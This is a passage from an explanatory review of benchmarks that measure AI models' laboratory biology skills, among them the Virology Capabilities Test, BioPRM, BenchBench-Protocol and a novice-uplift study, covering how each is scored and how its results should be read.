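The models did worst at generation. Even the best result left out more than half of the original protocol's steps, and at most about a third of the steps that models wrote matched any in the original. Liu and colleagues call this a "comprehensive failure", but the scores may exaggerate it. The paper describes the task as assembling steps given to the model, but its sample question asks for the key steps of an experiment in a single sentence. A model that answers with a short list, or with another valid method, will miss many of the original's steps.

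Liu and colleagues also built ProAgent, a system that searches their collection of protocols before it answers. It raised the share of steps recovered from 43% to 62%. But on 108 protocol questions from LAB-Bench, it got only four more right, a gain of about four percentage points. Some of the larger gain may have come from finding protocols very similar to the ones in the test.

### When a different protocol is right and a similar one is wrong

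To decide whether a model has included a step, BioProBench converts the text of each step into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It counts a step as present if the similarity to some step in the model's protocol is at least 0.7 on a scale where 1 is identical:

$$\text{step recall} = \frac{\text{original steps with a match of at least } 0.7}{\text{all original steps}}$$

Liu and colleagues chose this threshold because it separates relevant steps from irrelevant ones. But "keep the jar warm for 8 minutes" is highly relevant and would still ruin the yoghurt. "Pour the milk into a vacuum flask and leave it overnight" would work, but it might not count as a match because it shares few words with the original.

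The same word can also mean different things in different laboratories. *EXACT2*, a paper on translating protocols into a machine-readable form, points out that "overnight" means 12 hours in some laboratories and 18 in others. Sometimes the difference doesn't matter, but bacteria that double every hour would be 64 times as numerous after 18 hours as after 12 if they didn't run out of food. A similarity score doesn't show whether the difference matters.

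BioPlanner's functions remove differences in wording but not in method. In one example, the teacher wrote a standard way of concentrating DNA as eight calls, and the student's plan had the same eight plus four more for an extra rinse. Many laboratories include such a rinse, yet BioPlanner's formulas give the plan a precision of only 67% and an order distance of 0.5. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with function names. If the original uses "Mix" and the student picks "MixSubstance" from another protocol, the answer counts as wrong.

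Multiple-choice questions also have this problem. A sample question in BioProBench asks how many minutes to wait for preserved worms to settle on a coated slide. The options are 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. The answer is 30 because the original protocol specifies 30 minutes, though waiting 40 might work just as well.

Similarity scores may be good enough for ranking models. Over hundreds of protocols, a model that knows more biology should match the originals more often, and Liu and colleagues report that their step scores agree with expert judgement better than counts of matching keywords do. But the scores aren't good enough for estimating how many of a model's protocols would work, because they can overrate some protocols and underrate others. Unlike a low score on most written tests, a low similarity score is weak evidence that a model can't help, because the model could be writing excellent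 protocols that differ from the originals.

O'Donoghue and colleagues also tried having a model judge the protocols directly. They showed GPT-4 the original and a student's version without saying which was which. GPT-4 preferred the student's version about 40% of the time, so it was only slightly better than chance at picking the original. They couldn't tell whether the students' protocols were mostly correct or GPT-4 was a poor judge. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) takes a more promising approach, grading against weighted criteria drawn from changes that working scientists made.

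### Checking a protocol step by step

Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *BioPRM*, start from the same objection. They note that a mismatch with one reference protocol can't prove that a protocol is invalid, since there may be other legitimate methods. Their checker, a fairly small language model that they trained for the purpose, therefore sees only the aim of the experiment and the proposed protocol. It gives every step an error score, gives the whole protocol another, and classifies each suspected error as one of four types:

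- An action error is the wrong operation, such as freezing the jar when it should stay warm.
- An object error is the wrong material, such as vinegar in place of live yoghurt.
- A parameter error is a wrong condition, such as 8 minutes when the yoghurt needs 8 hours.
- A state error is a step whose preconditions are not in place, such as adding live yoghurt to milk that nobody has cooled.

A similarity score could easily miss the parameter error because the two instructions look alike. BioPRM's training addresses this by including pairs of protocols that differ in only one detail of one step. The model learns to give the faulty version a higher error score.

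On a test set of 2,649 protocols, BioPRM caught 70% of the faulty steps, and 85% of the steps it flagged were faulty. OpenAI's GPT-6-luna, a much newer general-purpose model than those in the BioProBench tests, caught 57%, and only 41% of its flags were correct. It also flagged errors in 43% of the error-free protocols, compared with 9% for BioPRM. The published figures imply that about 49% of the protocols in BioPRM's test were faulty, compared with 43% in GPT-6-luna's, so the two models may not have been tested on exactly the same set, but the difference in false alarms is too large for that to explain.

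The comparison still gives BioPRM an advantage, because Shao and colleagues created the test errors with the same methods they used for the errors in its training data. When a model writes a protocol from scratch, its mistakes may be less clear-cut, such as several steps that are each slightly wrong or an overall approach that doesn't suit the aim.

The checker also learned to identify errors from labeled text, not from failed experiments. Shao and colleagues say that experimental outcomes are usually unavailable when someone checks a protocol, and they present BioPRM as a way to review procedures before running them. Liu and colleagues also tested only text, and they acknowledge that this leaves out the images and videos scientists use in practice. Of the protocols that models wrote for these studies, only the 2023 protocol for freezing *E. coli* has a reported lab result.

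## The Virology Capabilities Test: troubleshooting questions written by virologists

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is based on problems that virologists had in their own experiments, whereas the protocols in ProtocolQA, BioLP-bench and BioPRM's test set fail because of mistakes inserted on purpose. Jasper Götting and colleagues published the VCT in April 2025. According to *An Expert Virology Benchmark*, from the research non-profit Center for AI Safety, they came mainly from SecureBio and the Center. The claim that o3 outperforms 94% of virologists comes from this test, and developers consider VCT scores when they decide on safeguards.

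### How the team made the questions

Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, the team recruited virologists by email and at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. Recruits needed at least one year of graduate-level research experience and had just under six years on average. In total, 68 of them submitted more than 500 questions. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025), a commentary co-written by one of the benchmark's authors, puts the number of contributors at 57, perhaps because it counts only people whose questions were kept.

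Other experts reviewed and edited every question, and writers and reviewers were anonymous to each other. People without expertise then tried to answer the questions by searching the web, and the team dropped any they could answer. This left 322 questions, 221 with an image and 101 with text only. They cover laboratory methods that could serve both medicine and misuse, along with closely related methods. The team left out general molecular and cell biology and a small amount of virology that it considered too hazardous.

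The search filter makes the test harder but less representative of laboratory work. A quick search would solve some real laboratory problems, and VCT excludes those. A beginner with only a search engine should do badly on the remaining questions, because the team removed the ones on which such people did well. A good model's advantage over a search engine will therefore look bigger on VCT than it would across all laboratory problems.

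### All or nothing

According to Zhang and colleagues, each VCT question comes with 4 to 10 statements, and the test-taker has to identify all the true ones, whereas most multiple-choice tests have one right answer per question. Here is an invented question about a school experiment in the VCT format.

A student puts a dot of green food colouring near the bottom of a strip of filter paper and stands the strip in a glass of salt water. As the water climbs the paper, it should separate the yellow and blue dyes by carrying them different distances. After 20 minutes the paper is wet to the top but almost white, and the water in the glass has turned green. Which of these statements are true?

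- The dot was probably below the surface of the water.
- Leaving the strip in the glass for another hour would bring out the colours.
- The dyes dissolve in salt water.
- The result shows that the colouring contains only one dye.
- A new strip in fresh salt water, with the dot higher up, would probably work.

The first, third and fifth statements are true. Someone who picks only the first and third gets no marks, and neither does someone who picks all three plus the second. An image question might replace the description with a photograph of the glass, so the test-taker would have to notice the green water.

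The rule is harsh, but with good reason. On an ordinary multiple-choice question, you can often find the answer by ruling out the others. Here you have to judge every statement separately, and you get no credit for half understanding the problem. This is closer to bench work, where a student who correctly worked out that the dot was under water would still waste an hour if they also believed that waiting would help.

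The rule also makes lucky guesses rare. A test-taker who flips a coin for each of $n$ statements gets the whole question right with probability

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^n$$

which is 6.3% for four statements, 3.1% for five and 0.1% for ten. The chance score for the whole test therefore cannot be more than about 6%, compared with 25% for a test with four options and one right answer. A score of 22% would be worse than guessing on the ordinary kind of test, but on VCT it is several times better.

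Even with strict marking, the statements can give hints. The first statement in the example raises the possibility that the dot was under water, which the student might never have considered. Test-takers can also answer VCT questions in their own words, without statements to choose from, but the expert baseline comes from the version with statements.

### The expert baseline

SecureBio gave portions of the test to about three dozen experts, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, a May 2026 press report. Each expert received questions from the areas of expertise they had named. AI Frontiers adds that they had not helped write or review any of the questions they answered. Zhang and colleagues report that on VCT and SecureBio's similar tests, experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and help from colleagues. They scored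 22.1% on average.

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%. People often quote this score alongside the virologists' average, but the two come from different sets of questions, since o3 answered the whole test and each virologist answered only a selection. The finding that o3 outperformed 94% of the virologists is fairer because it compares each virologist's score with o3's score on the same questions.

| Model | Share of experts it outperformed | Equivalent number out of 36 |
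|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 19 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% | 24 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 29 |
| o1 | 89% | 32 |
| o3 | 94% | 34 |

The percentages come from SecureBio and from AI Frontiers, which puts o3 at the 95th percentile. Each matches a whole number of people out of 36, so o3 apparently beat 34 virologists and failed to beat two. Because the group is so small, o3 could plausibly beat anywhere from about 81% to 99% of all comparable virologists.

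Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Google released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. Models were therefore better than the typical virologist at these questions more than a year before anyone published a test that could show it.

### Why did virologists score only 22%?

Specialists who answer questions in their own field, with the internet and up to half an hour for each, would normally expect to get more than a fifth of them right. Much of the explanation is probably the marking. Suppose that every question has seven statements, halfway between 4 and 10, and that a test-taker judges each one correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. Then

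$$\text{score} = p^7$$

and a score of 22.1% means that the virologists judged about 81% of the statements correctly. For o3's score of 43.8%, the figure is 89%. A gap of eight percentage points in single judgements becomes a twofold difference in the final score. In reality mistakes cluster, because someone who misunderstands an experiment will misjudge several statements about it, so the true shares are probably lower than 81% and 89%. But the marking rule clearly pushes every score down and can make modest differences in knowledge look large.

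o3 was marked by the same rule as the virologists, so the marking can't explain why it did better. A more likely reason is that virologists specialize narrowly. Two virologists may both list a technique as a strength when each has used it on only one kind of cell. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) warns that published human baselines on tests like this probably underestimate experts with experience in a question's specific subject.

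The ban on asking colleagues also means that the baseline measures what specialists can do without the help they normally rely on. The virologist who wrote SecureBio's account recalls that solving a problem during their PhD usually meant consulting several colleagues who had spent between two and twenty years on variations of one technique. Hindustan Times reports that teams of top virologists perform about as well as models that score 55% to 61%, but it does not say how the teams were tested. If the figure is right, a group can answer most of the questions that defeat a lone virologist.

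Some answers in the key may also be wrong. A few virologists agreed on each one, and the team checked it by peer review, not by repeating the experiment. During testing, SecureBio noticed that the models' answers to some questions consistently differed from the key. But errors in the key can't be the main reason for the low scores. If one answer in ten were wrong, a perfect virologist would still score about 90%.

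Errors in the key could still favour the models. SecureBio interprets the results as a form of "the wisdom of the crowd", in which models are better than individual experts at identifying what experts as a group believe. The group is usually right, but when it is wrong, a model that has learned the common view will score higher than an expert who knows better. For instance, many cooks wrongly believe that searing a steak seals in the juices. If cooks wrote the answer key, a model that had read thousands of recipes would outscore a cook who had weighed steaks before and after cooking.

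Strict marking most plausibly explains much of the low expert score, and the models' lead most plausibly comes mostly from breadth. The models know something about every technique, whereas a virologist knows a few very well. Outscoring specialists working alone is impressive, but it is easier than matching the advice available in a working laboratory.

### Scores since o3

Models have improved considerably since then. Developers report some of the more recent scores in model cards, which describe a new model and its test results. The table shows SecureBio's original results alongside figures from the Grok 4.1 card and xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), *Grok 4.5 Model Card* and *Grok 4.6 Model Card*.

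| Test-taker | Score | Questions | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 22.1% | Selected to match their expertise | SecureBio |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | 33.6% | All | SecureBio |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.6% | All | SecureBio |
| o3 | 43.8% | All | SecureBio |
| Grok 4 (in the 2025 card) | 60% | Text only | xAI |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 61% | Text only | xAI |
| Grok 4 (in the 2026 card) | 55% | Not specified | xAI |
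| Grok 4.20 | 54% | Not specified | xAI |
| Grok 4.5 | 65.5% | Not specified | xAI |
| Grok 4.6 | 67.4% | Not specified | xAI |

Grok 4 appears twice, with scores five points apart, and xAI doesn't explain the change. If both scores are for the 101 text-only questions, they differ by only about five questions, which could be chance. xAI may instead have added the image questions for the later card, but those should have helped Grok 4.20, which scored 66% on FigQA, a test of reading scientific figures, compared with 29% for Grok 4. Yet Grok 4.20 finished a point behind Grok 4. Either way, differences of a few points between cards are not worth interpreting.

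Grok 4.5 and Grok 4.6 probably took the full test. Their scores exactly match 211 and 217 correct answers out of 322, and no whole number of correct answers out of 101 gives either percentage. The six-question difference between them is too small to show that the newer model is better, but both scored clearly higher than o3.

Scores have risen even more steeply since the first chatbots. In *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks*, Justen (2025) ran each of 27 models ten times on the text-only questions. Between November 2022 and April 2025, the top score rose more than fourfold, to twice the experts' level, so the best model at the start must have scored roughly 10% or less, not far above guessing.

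Models with higher VCT scores have not always scored higher on other troubleshooting tests. In xAI's 2025 card, Grok 4.1 is one point ahead of Grok 4 on VCT but ten points behind it on BioLP-bench, 37% to 47%. Grok 4.6 scored slightly higher than Grok 4.5 on VCT but lower on an open-ended version of ProtocolQA, 79.6% to 87.0%. Chance could account for some of these differences, but the other two tests don't support concluding from VCT scores alone that each newer model was at least as good at troubleshooting as the one before it.

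xAI has also built an internal companion test, which it calls Biosecurity VCT, with more troubleshooting questions about methods open to misuse. Grok 4.6 scored 47.8% on it, about 20 points below its score on the original. The new questions may simply be harder. Alternatively, the original questions may have become easier for models for reasons other than better troubleshooting, for example because developers have trained them on similar material. That is less of a danger than with LAB-Bench, because SecureBio has not published VCT's answers. It does license its tests to AI companies, however, as Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, an account of SecureBio's work, mention.

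A score of 67% leaves room for improvement, so VCT still separates strong models from weaker ones, but how much room is uncertain. If some answers in the answer key are wrong, even the best possible model would score below 100%, and as scores rise, a larger share of the remaining "errors" will be questions the model answered correctly.

### Does the test capture tacit knowledge?

SecureBio calls VCT its "flagship tacit knowledge benchmark". It argues that textbooks and exam-style tests leave out most of what a researcher needs when an experiment fails, and that this knowledge resides "not in textbooks but in lab meetings and hallway conversations". VCT tries to recreate the kind of conversation in which a researcher shows a colleague a photograph of some cells and a page from a lab notebook, describes what they plan to try next, and gets advice that neither of them would think to publish.

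One objection is that anything in a question has already been put into words, so the test can measure at most what Collins calls weak tacit knowledge.

The models' success strengthens this objection. SecureBio suggests that the models pieced together the equivalent of conversations with hundreds of specialists from papers, online forums and patents. If so, much of the knowledge was already available in writing, scattered in fragments that no single virologist had time to read. A question can then be "Google-proof", in that a non-expert could not find the answer by searching, even if the answer has been written down. A high VCT score is evidence that models have this knowledge and that it was less tacit than virologists had assumed.

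The image questions are a partial exception, because images make it possible to test skills that are hard to put into words. An experienced baker can see that a dough has risen enough but may struggle to explain how. You can test that skill by showing the baker a photograph and asking whether the dough is ready. Most VCT questions include an image, so some of them may test a trained eye in the same way. It is unclear how many do, because a test-taker can sometimes work out the answer from the text alone. Running the same models on the same questions without the images would show how much their scores depend on the images.

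Even a good image question starts after somebody has decided what to photograph. In the food colouring example, a student who thought only the paper mattered might photograph the white strip and leave out the green water.

Ho and Berg nevertheless consider VCT much more informative about real-world risk than LAB-Bench or WMDP, a set of textbook-style questions about hazardous knowledge. They point out that ProtocolQA's planted mistakes may not resemble the ones people make, and that someone working from a published protocol can look up the correct version. VCT's problems come from people who had the right instructions and still got stuck, which seems a real advantage because a protocol rarely explains what to do when you followed it and it didn't work.

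An untrained person may not benefit from the same advice. SecureBio accepts that asking such detailed questions already takes considerable expertise, but argues that tutorials, manuals and AI models can bring a beginner to the point where only an experienced colleague could help, and that VCT covers exactly the problems on which virologists expect people to fail without such help. This is plausible for someone who has weeks to learn, but it assumes that beginners will get stuck at the same places as the graduate students and researchers who wrote the questions, and that they will recognise where they are stuck. Someone who has never done the experiment may go wrong much earlier, on a step that no virologist thought worth asking about.

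After finishing the benchmark, SecureBio asked some of the participating virologists whether a model that performed as well as they did on such problems would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all of them expected large gains. They all said they did not currently use language models in their work, so their answers were predictions rather than reports of experience.

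## Benchmarks built from the records of real experiments

Laboratories keep notes on what they did, observed and changed. In 2026 several groups began turning such notes into tests. They find a point at which a scientist made a decision, give a model the information the scientist had, hide the decision and ask the model to make it. *K-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of real requests to scientific AI agents, says the advantage of one of these tests is that its mix of tasks comes from laboratory practice, whereas most benchmark writers invent their tasks. Scientists usually change a protocol to get an experiment to work with the equipment and materials they have.

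### From a scientist's edit to a question

Benchling, which makes software that many biologists use to record their work, published *BenchBench-Protocol* in August 2026. The scientists who contributed to it had adapted published protocols for their own experiments. Benchling compared each adapted version with the original to identify what the scientist had changed and which later steps had to change as a result.

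The team drafted a question and a rubric from each difference. The question was phrased as a scientist might type it to a chatbot, and the rubric listed weighted criteria for a good answer. At least two reviewers, all with a PhD in a relevant field and at least three years' experience as a scientist, then rated every question and rubric. The team kept only tasks with one of the top two ratings for relevance, scientific soundness, accuracy of the rubric and overall quality. That left 149 tasks from 96 published protocols, nearly three-quarters of them about proteins, cell culture, cloning or imaging.

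In *Can LLMs work in the wet lab?*, Benchling's co-founder Singhal presents the benchmark as a test of whether models can troubleshoot and optimise protocols like expert scientists, but troubleshooting is the main purpose of only 29 tasks, and adapting a procedure is the main purpose of another 14. More tasks ask the model to check a plan (38) or interpret a result (35), and 23 are mainly about what to record so that somebody can understand the experiment later. These are all real parts of laboratory work, but they mean that the overall score doesn't measure troubleshooting alone.

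### Scoring an answer with a rubric

The model receives the question and the published protocol, can search the internet, and answers in its own words. A second model, GPT-5.6 Terra, then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 on each criterion, where 1 means partial credit. If criterion $i$ has weight $w_i$ and the answer gets $s_i$ on it, then

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{2\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a cook has a recipe for one litre of yoghurt in which the hot milk stands for half an hour before she adds the live yoghurt. She wants to make four litres in one big pot and asks what to change. A big pot cools much more slowly, so the milk would still be too hot after half an hour. According to her notes, she waited until a thermometer read 43 °C. The table shows a possible rubric and the marks for two answers, one that keeps the half-hour wait and one that tells her to use a thermometer.

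| Criterion | Weight | Keeps the half-hour wait | Uses a thermometer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the live yoghurt at 43 °C, however long the cooling takes | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Use four times as much live yoghurt | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Write down how long the cooling took | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Chill the finished yoghurt in small containers | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **12/20 = 60%** | **11/20 = 55%** |

Following the higher-scoring answer ruins four litres of milk. The other answer leaves out some good advice but produces yoghurt. Giving the temperature more weight would fix this example, and Benchling does weight its criteria by importance. But under any scoring rule that adds up points, an answer can make up for a mistake that would ruin the experiment by getting enough minor things right.

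A score of 60% means that a model's answers earned, on average, 60% of the available points. A model with that score could have almost any success rate if its answers were tried at the bench.

### Nine models, ten attempts each

Each model attempted every task ten times. The table gives its average score and the average of its best score on each task.

| Model | Average attempt | Best of ten |
|---|---|---|
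| Claude Opus 5 | 59.2% | 75.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47.1% | 57.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 45.7% | 62.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.3% | 57.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 41.3% | 52.7% |
| Inkling | 39.4% | 54.1% |
| Grok 4.5 | 38.9% | 53.3% |
| GLM 5.2 | 36.9% | 54.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 34.1% | 47.6% |

Claude Opus 5 is clearly ahead. The order at the bottom is less informative because refusals and answers in the wrong format scored zero. GLM 5.2 lost 12% of its attempts to bad formatting. If those attempts had scored as well as its others, its average would have been about 42%, slightly above GPT-5.6 Luna's.

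When the best of ten attempts counts, Claude Opus 5 gains 16 of the 41 points it was missing. Kimi K3 overtakes GPT-5.6 Sol because its answers vary more, including both worse and more complete ones. Benchling treats these figures as an upper bound, since reaching them requires someone to pick the best of the ten answers every time. The grader can do that using the rubric, which a scientist would not have. Marking errors probably also inflate the figures, because the highest of ten marks is more likely than an average one to be too generous.

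Scores also depend on the grader. GPT-5.6 Terra marked its own answers as well as the other models', so Benchling had Claude Opus 5 re-mark the answers to 20 of the tasks. The two graders gave the same mark on 81% of the criteria, and both ranked Claude Opus 5 first. But Claude Opus 5 gave all nine models higher scores than GPT-5.6 Terra did, by 5.7 points on average and by 10.6 points for its own answers. Claude Opus 5's lead looks solid, but the 59.2% figure could easily have been several points higher with a different grader.

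No human expert has taken the test, so, as with ProtocolQA2, nobody knows whether the best model is better or worse than a good scientist. The reviewers confirmed that the questions were answerable, but they didn't answer them without seeing the rubric. Benchling chose difficult tasks, so the models might do much better on the routine adjustments that make up most laboratory work.

The models did comparatively well at drawing conclusions from experimental evidence, but worse on tasks that required judging which approach an expert would consider most likely to work. In Singhal's examples, they accepted a measurement without considering calibration, treated a sample as pure despite visible evidence that it wasn't, and overlooked small changes in physical technique that can ruin an experiment.

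### Reading raw evidence

BenchBench-Protocol's tasks are mostly about text, but much laboratory evidence consists of images and instrument readings. Models already read published figures well, as their FigQA scores show, but scientists choose those figures for clarity. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, argues that tests built on such images may miss the ambiguity, failed experiments and conflicting observations of daily work.

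According to DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), a Chinese press report, OpenAI drew the 100 tasks in its BioBasicsBench from real experiments with Ligo, a company that designs enzymes. The model gets raw material such as microscope images, instrument readings, photographs of bacterial colonies, and images of gels, which show DNA fragments as bands sorted by size. It has to read the data, spot errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion.

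GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available credit, compared with 43.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made both models and the test. According to DeepTech, OpenAI warned that a higher score doesn't mean a model can make reliable judgements in a laboratory, and that interpreting images, checking controls and taking account of the experimental situation all need more work.

Two of GPT-6 Astra's mistakes could have very different consequences in a lab. In one task, it had to use a gel to find a bacterial colony with the right DNA. It correctly saw two patterns of bands but mixed up which was which and chose the wrong colony. A scientist who followed this advice might spend days growing the wrong bacteria. In another task, it counted the colonies on a plate and got a total about 12% too high, which is often tolerable. But it had missed some colonies and counted some empty spots, and these mistakes partly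 cancel out, so the total makes the model look better at seeing colonies than it is. If there were 100 colonies and it missed 10, for example, it must have counted 22 that weren't there to reach 112.

*LabOPBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models use laboratory images at all. Its 756 questions cover organic chemistry and materials science, not biology, and are based on laboratory photographs, instrument screens and other records. Most concern a decision during an experiment, such as how to separate a product from a mixture. Twenty-two contributors with laboratory experience wrote the questions and recorded acceptable alternative answers for each. The best of eight models, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 45.8%.

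The researchers then replaced the image in each of 100 chemistry questions with one that didn't belong to the question. The models' average score fell from 37.5% to 19.3%. The models were using the images, since a model that answered from the text alone would have scored the same with any picture. The fall doesn't measure exactly how much the right image helps, because a wrong image can also mislead, and the models might have scored more than 19.3% with no image. The same control would be worth running on the Virology Capabilities Test.

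On the same 100 questions, five participants at PhD level averaged 45.9%, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 43.7%, and five undergraduates averaged 31.0%. With so few people, a two-point gap isn't enough to tell whether the PhD group was better than the model, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. More strikingly, trained chemists earned less than half of the available credit. Either the questions were difficult even for them, or the rubrics were too strict about what counts as a good answer.

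Three-quarters of the errors in the best three models' answers came from misreading the evidence or from giving an explanation or recommendation that didn't fit it. One task called for a representative sample from a mixture of liquid and solid. A model suggested removing the solid and testing only the clear liquid, which wouldn't represent the whole mixture.

### Choosing the next experiment

In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) test a harder kind of decision. The benchmark, which their company Gamow Labs published in September 2026, is unrelated to FutureHouse's LAB-Bench or its successor LABBench2. Each of its 20 tasks contains the records that a drug discovery or genomics laboratory had when it made a real decision. An agent (a model that works through many steps with software tools) must search the records without being told what matters and commit to a next step. The score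 is the share of 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria that the agent's answer meets.

GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three agents scored between 18% and 30%. Each agent tried every task once, and the margin of error for the top two is about seven or eight points.

The agents were much better at interpreting past experiments than at choosing new ones. They met 47% of the criteria for identifying what something was, but only 21% of those that required a choice, a commitment or a ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

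To test whether some criteria were unreasonable, Reilly and colleagues took five central decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, directing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had. The model then got all five right.

In one of these tasks, several treatments killed cells, and one compound also strongly activated a signalling pathway early on. The records didn't show whether the signal caused the deaths or merely accompanied them. Four of the five agents designed an experiment to find out but ranked it second. GPT-6 Astra's score rose from 20% to 75% with the added sentence, which instructed it to rank first the experiment that "could tell a cause from a bystander".

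Each hint was run only once, but luck is an unlikely explanation. If GPT-6 Astra had a 20% chance of getting each decision right on a second try without help, it would have got all five right about once in 3,000 times. Reilly and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but don't reliably use it. That seems right about the biology, but knowing which consideration should decide the matter is a large part of experimental judgement, and the sentence about causes and bystanders supplies it. An experienced supervisor could give such a hint, but a novice could not. In another task, about preparing DNA for sequencing, the hint corrected the central decision but raised the overall score only from 35% to 40%.

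### Was the recorded decision the right one?

A laboratory's records show what people chose to do, which may not have been the only good option or even a good one. In the yoghurt example, another cook might have made four separate litres and kept the original timing. Her plan would work, but it would earn no points for the thermometer under the rubric. Scientists also make choices for reasons that have little to do with science, such as what is in the freezer or which machine is free. Singhal says Benchling tries to separate these idiosyncratic decisions from sound reasoning, and its expert reviewers should catch many of them. But *BenchBench-Protocol* describes no comparison of experimental results before and after each change, so the reviewers' opinion is the main evidence that a change was an improvement.

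Making a test harder can worsen the problem. Gamow Labs reworked tasks that a model could pass trivially. Sensible decisions are the easiest to guess, so this may remove some of them and keep the odd ones. Biologists checked every task, which should limit this effect.

Even so, the existence of several good options can't easily explain the worst results. Suppose that in each of the 13 cases where an experiment had to come first, the laboratory had two equally good candidates and tossed a coin. An agent that always picked one of the two would disagree with the laboratory all 13 times with a probability of

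$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{13} \approx 0.0001$$

or about once in 8,000 tries. With four equally good candidates, the probability would still be only about 2%. The agents probably did choose worse experiments in many of these cases, unless the laboratories had consistent reasons that were missing from the records, such as cost.

A more direct solution is to check whether an answer works rather than whether it matches what somebody did. *BenchBench-Cloning*, also from Benchling, takes its 50 protocol tasks from laboratory notebooks but runs each answer in a simulator, which accepts any route that leads to the right piece of DNA. Most answers fail even without a penalty for originality, though GPT-6 Astra, given ten attempts, solved 36 of the 50 tasks at least once. A simulator needs exact rules, which cloning has to an unusual degree, and nobody has a comparable simulator for judging whether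 cells look healthy.

Another solution is to ask for a measurement instead of a decision, because a measured value doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* introduces MedChemBench, in which some problems require a model to predict how compounds behaved in later experiments that it isn't shown. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the credit, but the 99 problems come from published research, so a model may have seen the results in training. Private laboratory records make such leaks much less likely, which is one of the best arguments for using them.

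The companies involved also have a commercial interest in the results. Benchling sells software for laboratory records and automation, along with an AI system that designs experiments, according to R&D World's *Benchling bets lab automation can ground AI co-scientists in the physical world*. It also offers to help companies evaluate and improve their AI. Gamow Labs advertises that it can produce more tasks like those in its benchmark. Both companies benefit if models look promising but in need of real laboratory data. OpenAI benefits if its newest model looks much better than the last. These interests don't show that the scores are wrong, but they make independent re-runs valuable, and private tasks make such re-runs harder.

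Using real records makes written tests more like lab work. The model has to find the relevant facts in messy evidence, whereas the writers of most troubleshooting questions pick them out in advance. It also has to choose what to do next without a list of options. But the records are fixed, while a scientist in the lab can look at the dish again if a photograph is unclear, and may notice the effects of a bad choice within days. The models in these tests can do neither, and nobody carries out their advice on real samples.

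These benchmarks also don't show what would happen when a less experienced person reads the advice. In one *BenchBench-Cloning* task, the systems had to design a set of DNA constructs for an experiment. Of the 39 sets submitted, 38 contained four correct constructs, and every construction step in those sets ran as written. None included the fifth construct, a control needed to rule out another explanation for the result. The paper warns that failed plans like these usually read as complete and well reasoned, and are "convincing enough to mislead the users most likely to rely on them", the people with the least lab experience.

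## Novices answering the written tests with a model's help

In the benchmarks covered so far, examiners grade the model's answers directly. Zhang and colleagues, most of them from the American AI firm Scale AI or from SecureBio, added a human user in a study published in February 2026. They had novices answer written biology questions with and without models. The study involved no laboratory work.

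### Who took part

The researchers classed the study's 57 participants as novices based on their self-reported backgrounds. Forty-seven had studied science or engineering and could program in Python. They did the coding tasks, usually one each, and each stayed in one condition. The other ten, with backgrounds in subjects such as English, film and psychology, answered everything else over two months. They alternated between the two conditions from question to question, which should reduce the effect of differences in ability.

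"Novice" was a fairly loose label. One person in the internet-only condition mentioned drawing on "past wet lab work". Some participants had experience testing language models or writing prompts, so they were probably better at using models than most beginners.

In one condition, participants could search the internet but had to avoid AI, including the AI summaries in search results. In the other, they could also use several models as they liked, among them OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They could request one long report an hour from Gemini Deep Research, which searches the web.

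| Task set | Content | Tasks | Time limit for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | Troubleshooting | 60 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical problems in work with pathogens | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Common techniques, troubleshooting and calculations | 40 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | Papers, figures, sequences and protocols | 28 | 1.5 hours |
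| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard academic questions | 18 | 4 hours |
| World Class Biology | Research problems with short answers | 20 | 6 hours |
| Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark | Coding, including control of simulated lab equipment | 3 | 5 hours |
| Long-Form Virology | A design exercise in six parts | 1 | 13 hours |

Participants recorded their best answer so far and their confidence in it every 30 minutes. They stopped when time ran out or when they had made no real progress since the last checkpoint.

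### How much the models helped

Novices did better with models on seven of the eight task sets. Zhang and colleagues describe the overall gain as 4.16-fold, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This is an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a right answer rather than the share of answers that are right. If accuracy is $p_0$ without models and $p_1$ with them, then

$$\text{odds ratio} = \frac{p_1/(1-p_1)}{p_0/(1-p_0)}$$

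The adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. A rise from 5% to 18% would multiply accuracy by 3.6 but give an odds ratio of about 4.2. The two measures differ more on easier questions. An odds ratio of 4.16 would raise an accuracy of 50% to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as high.

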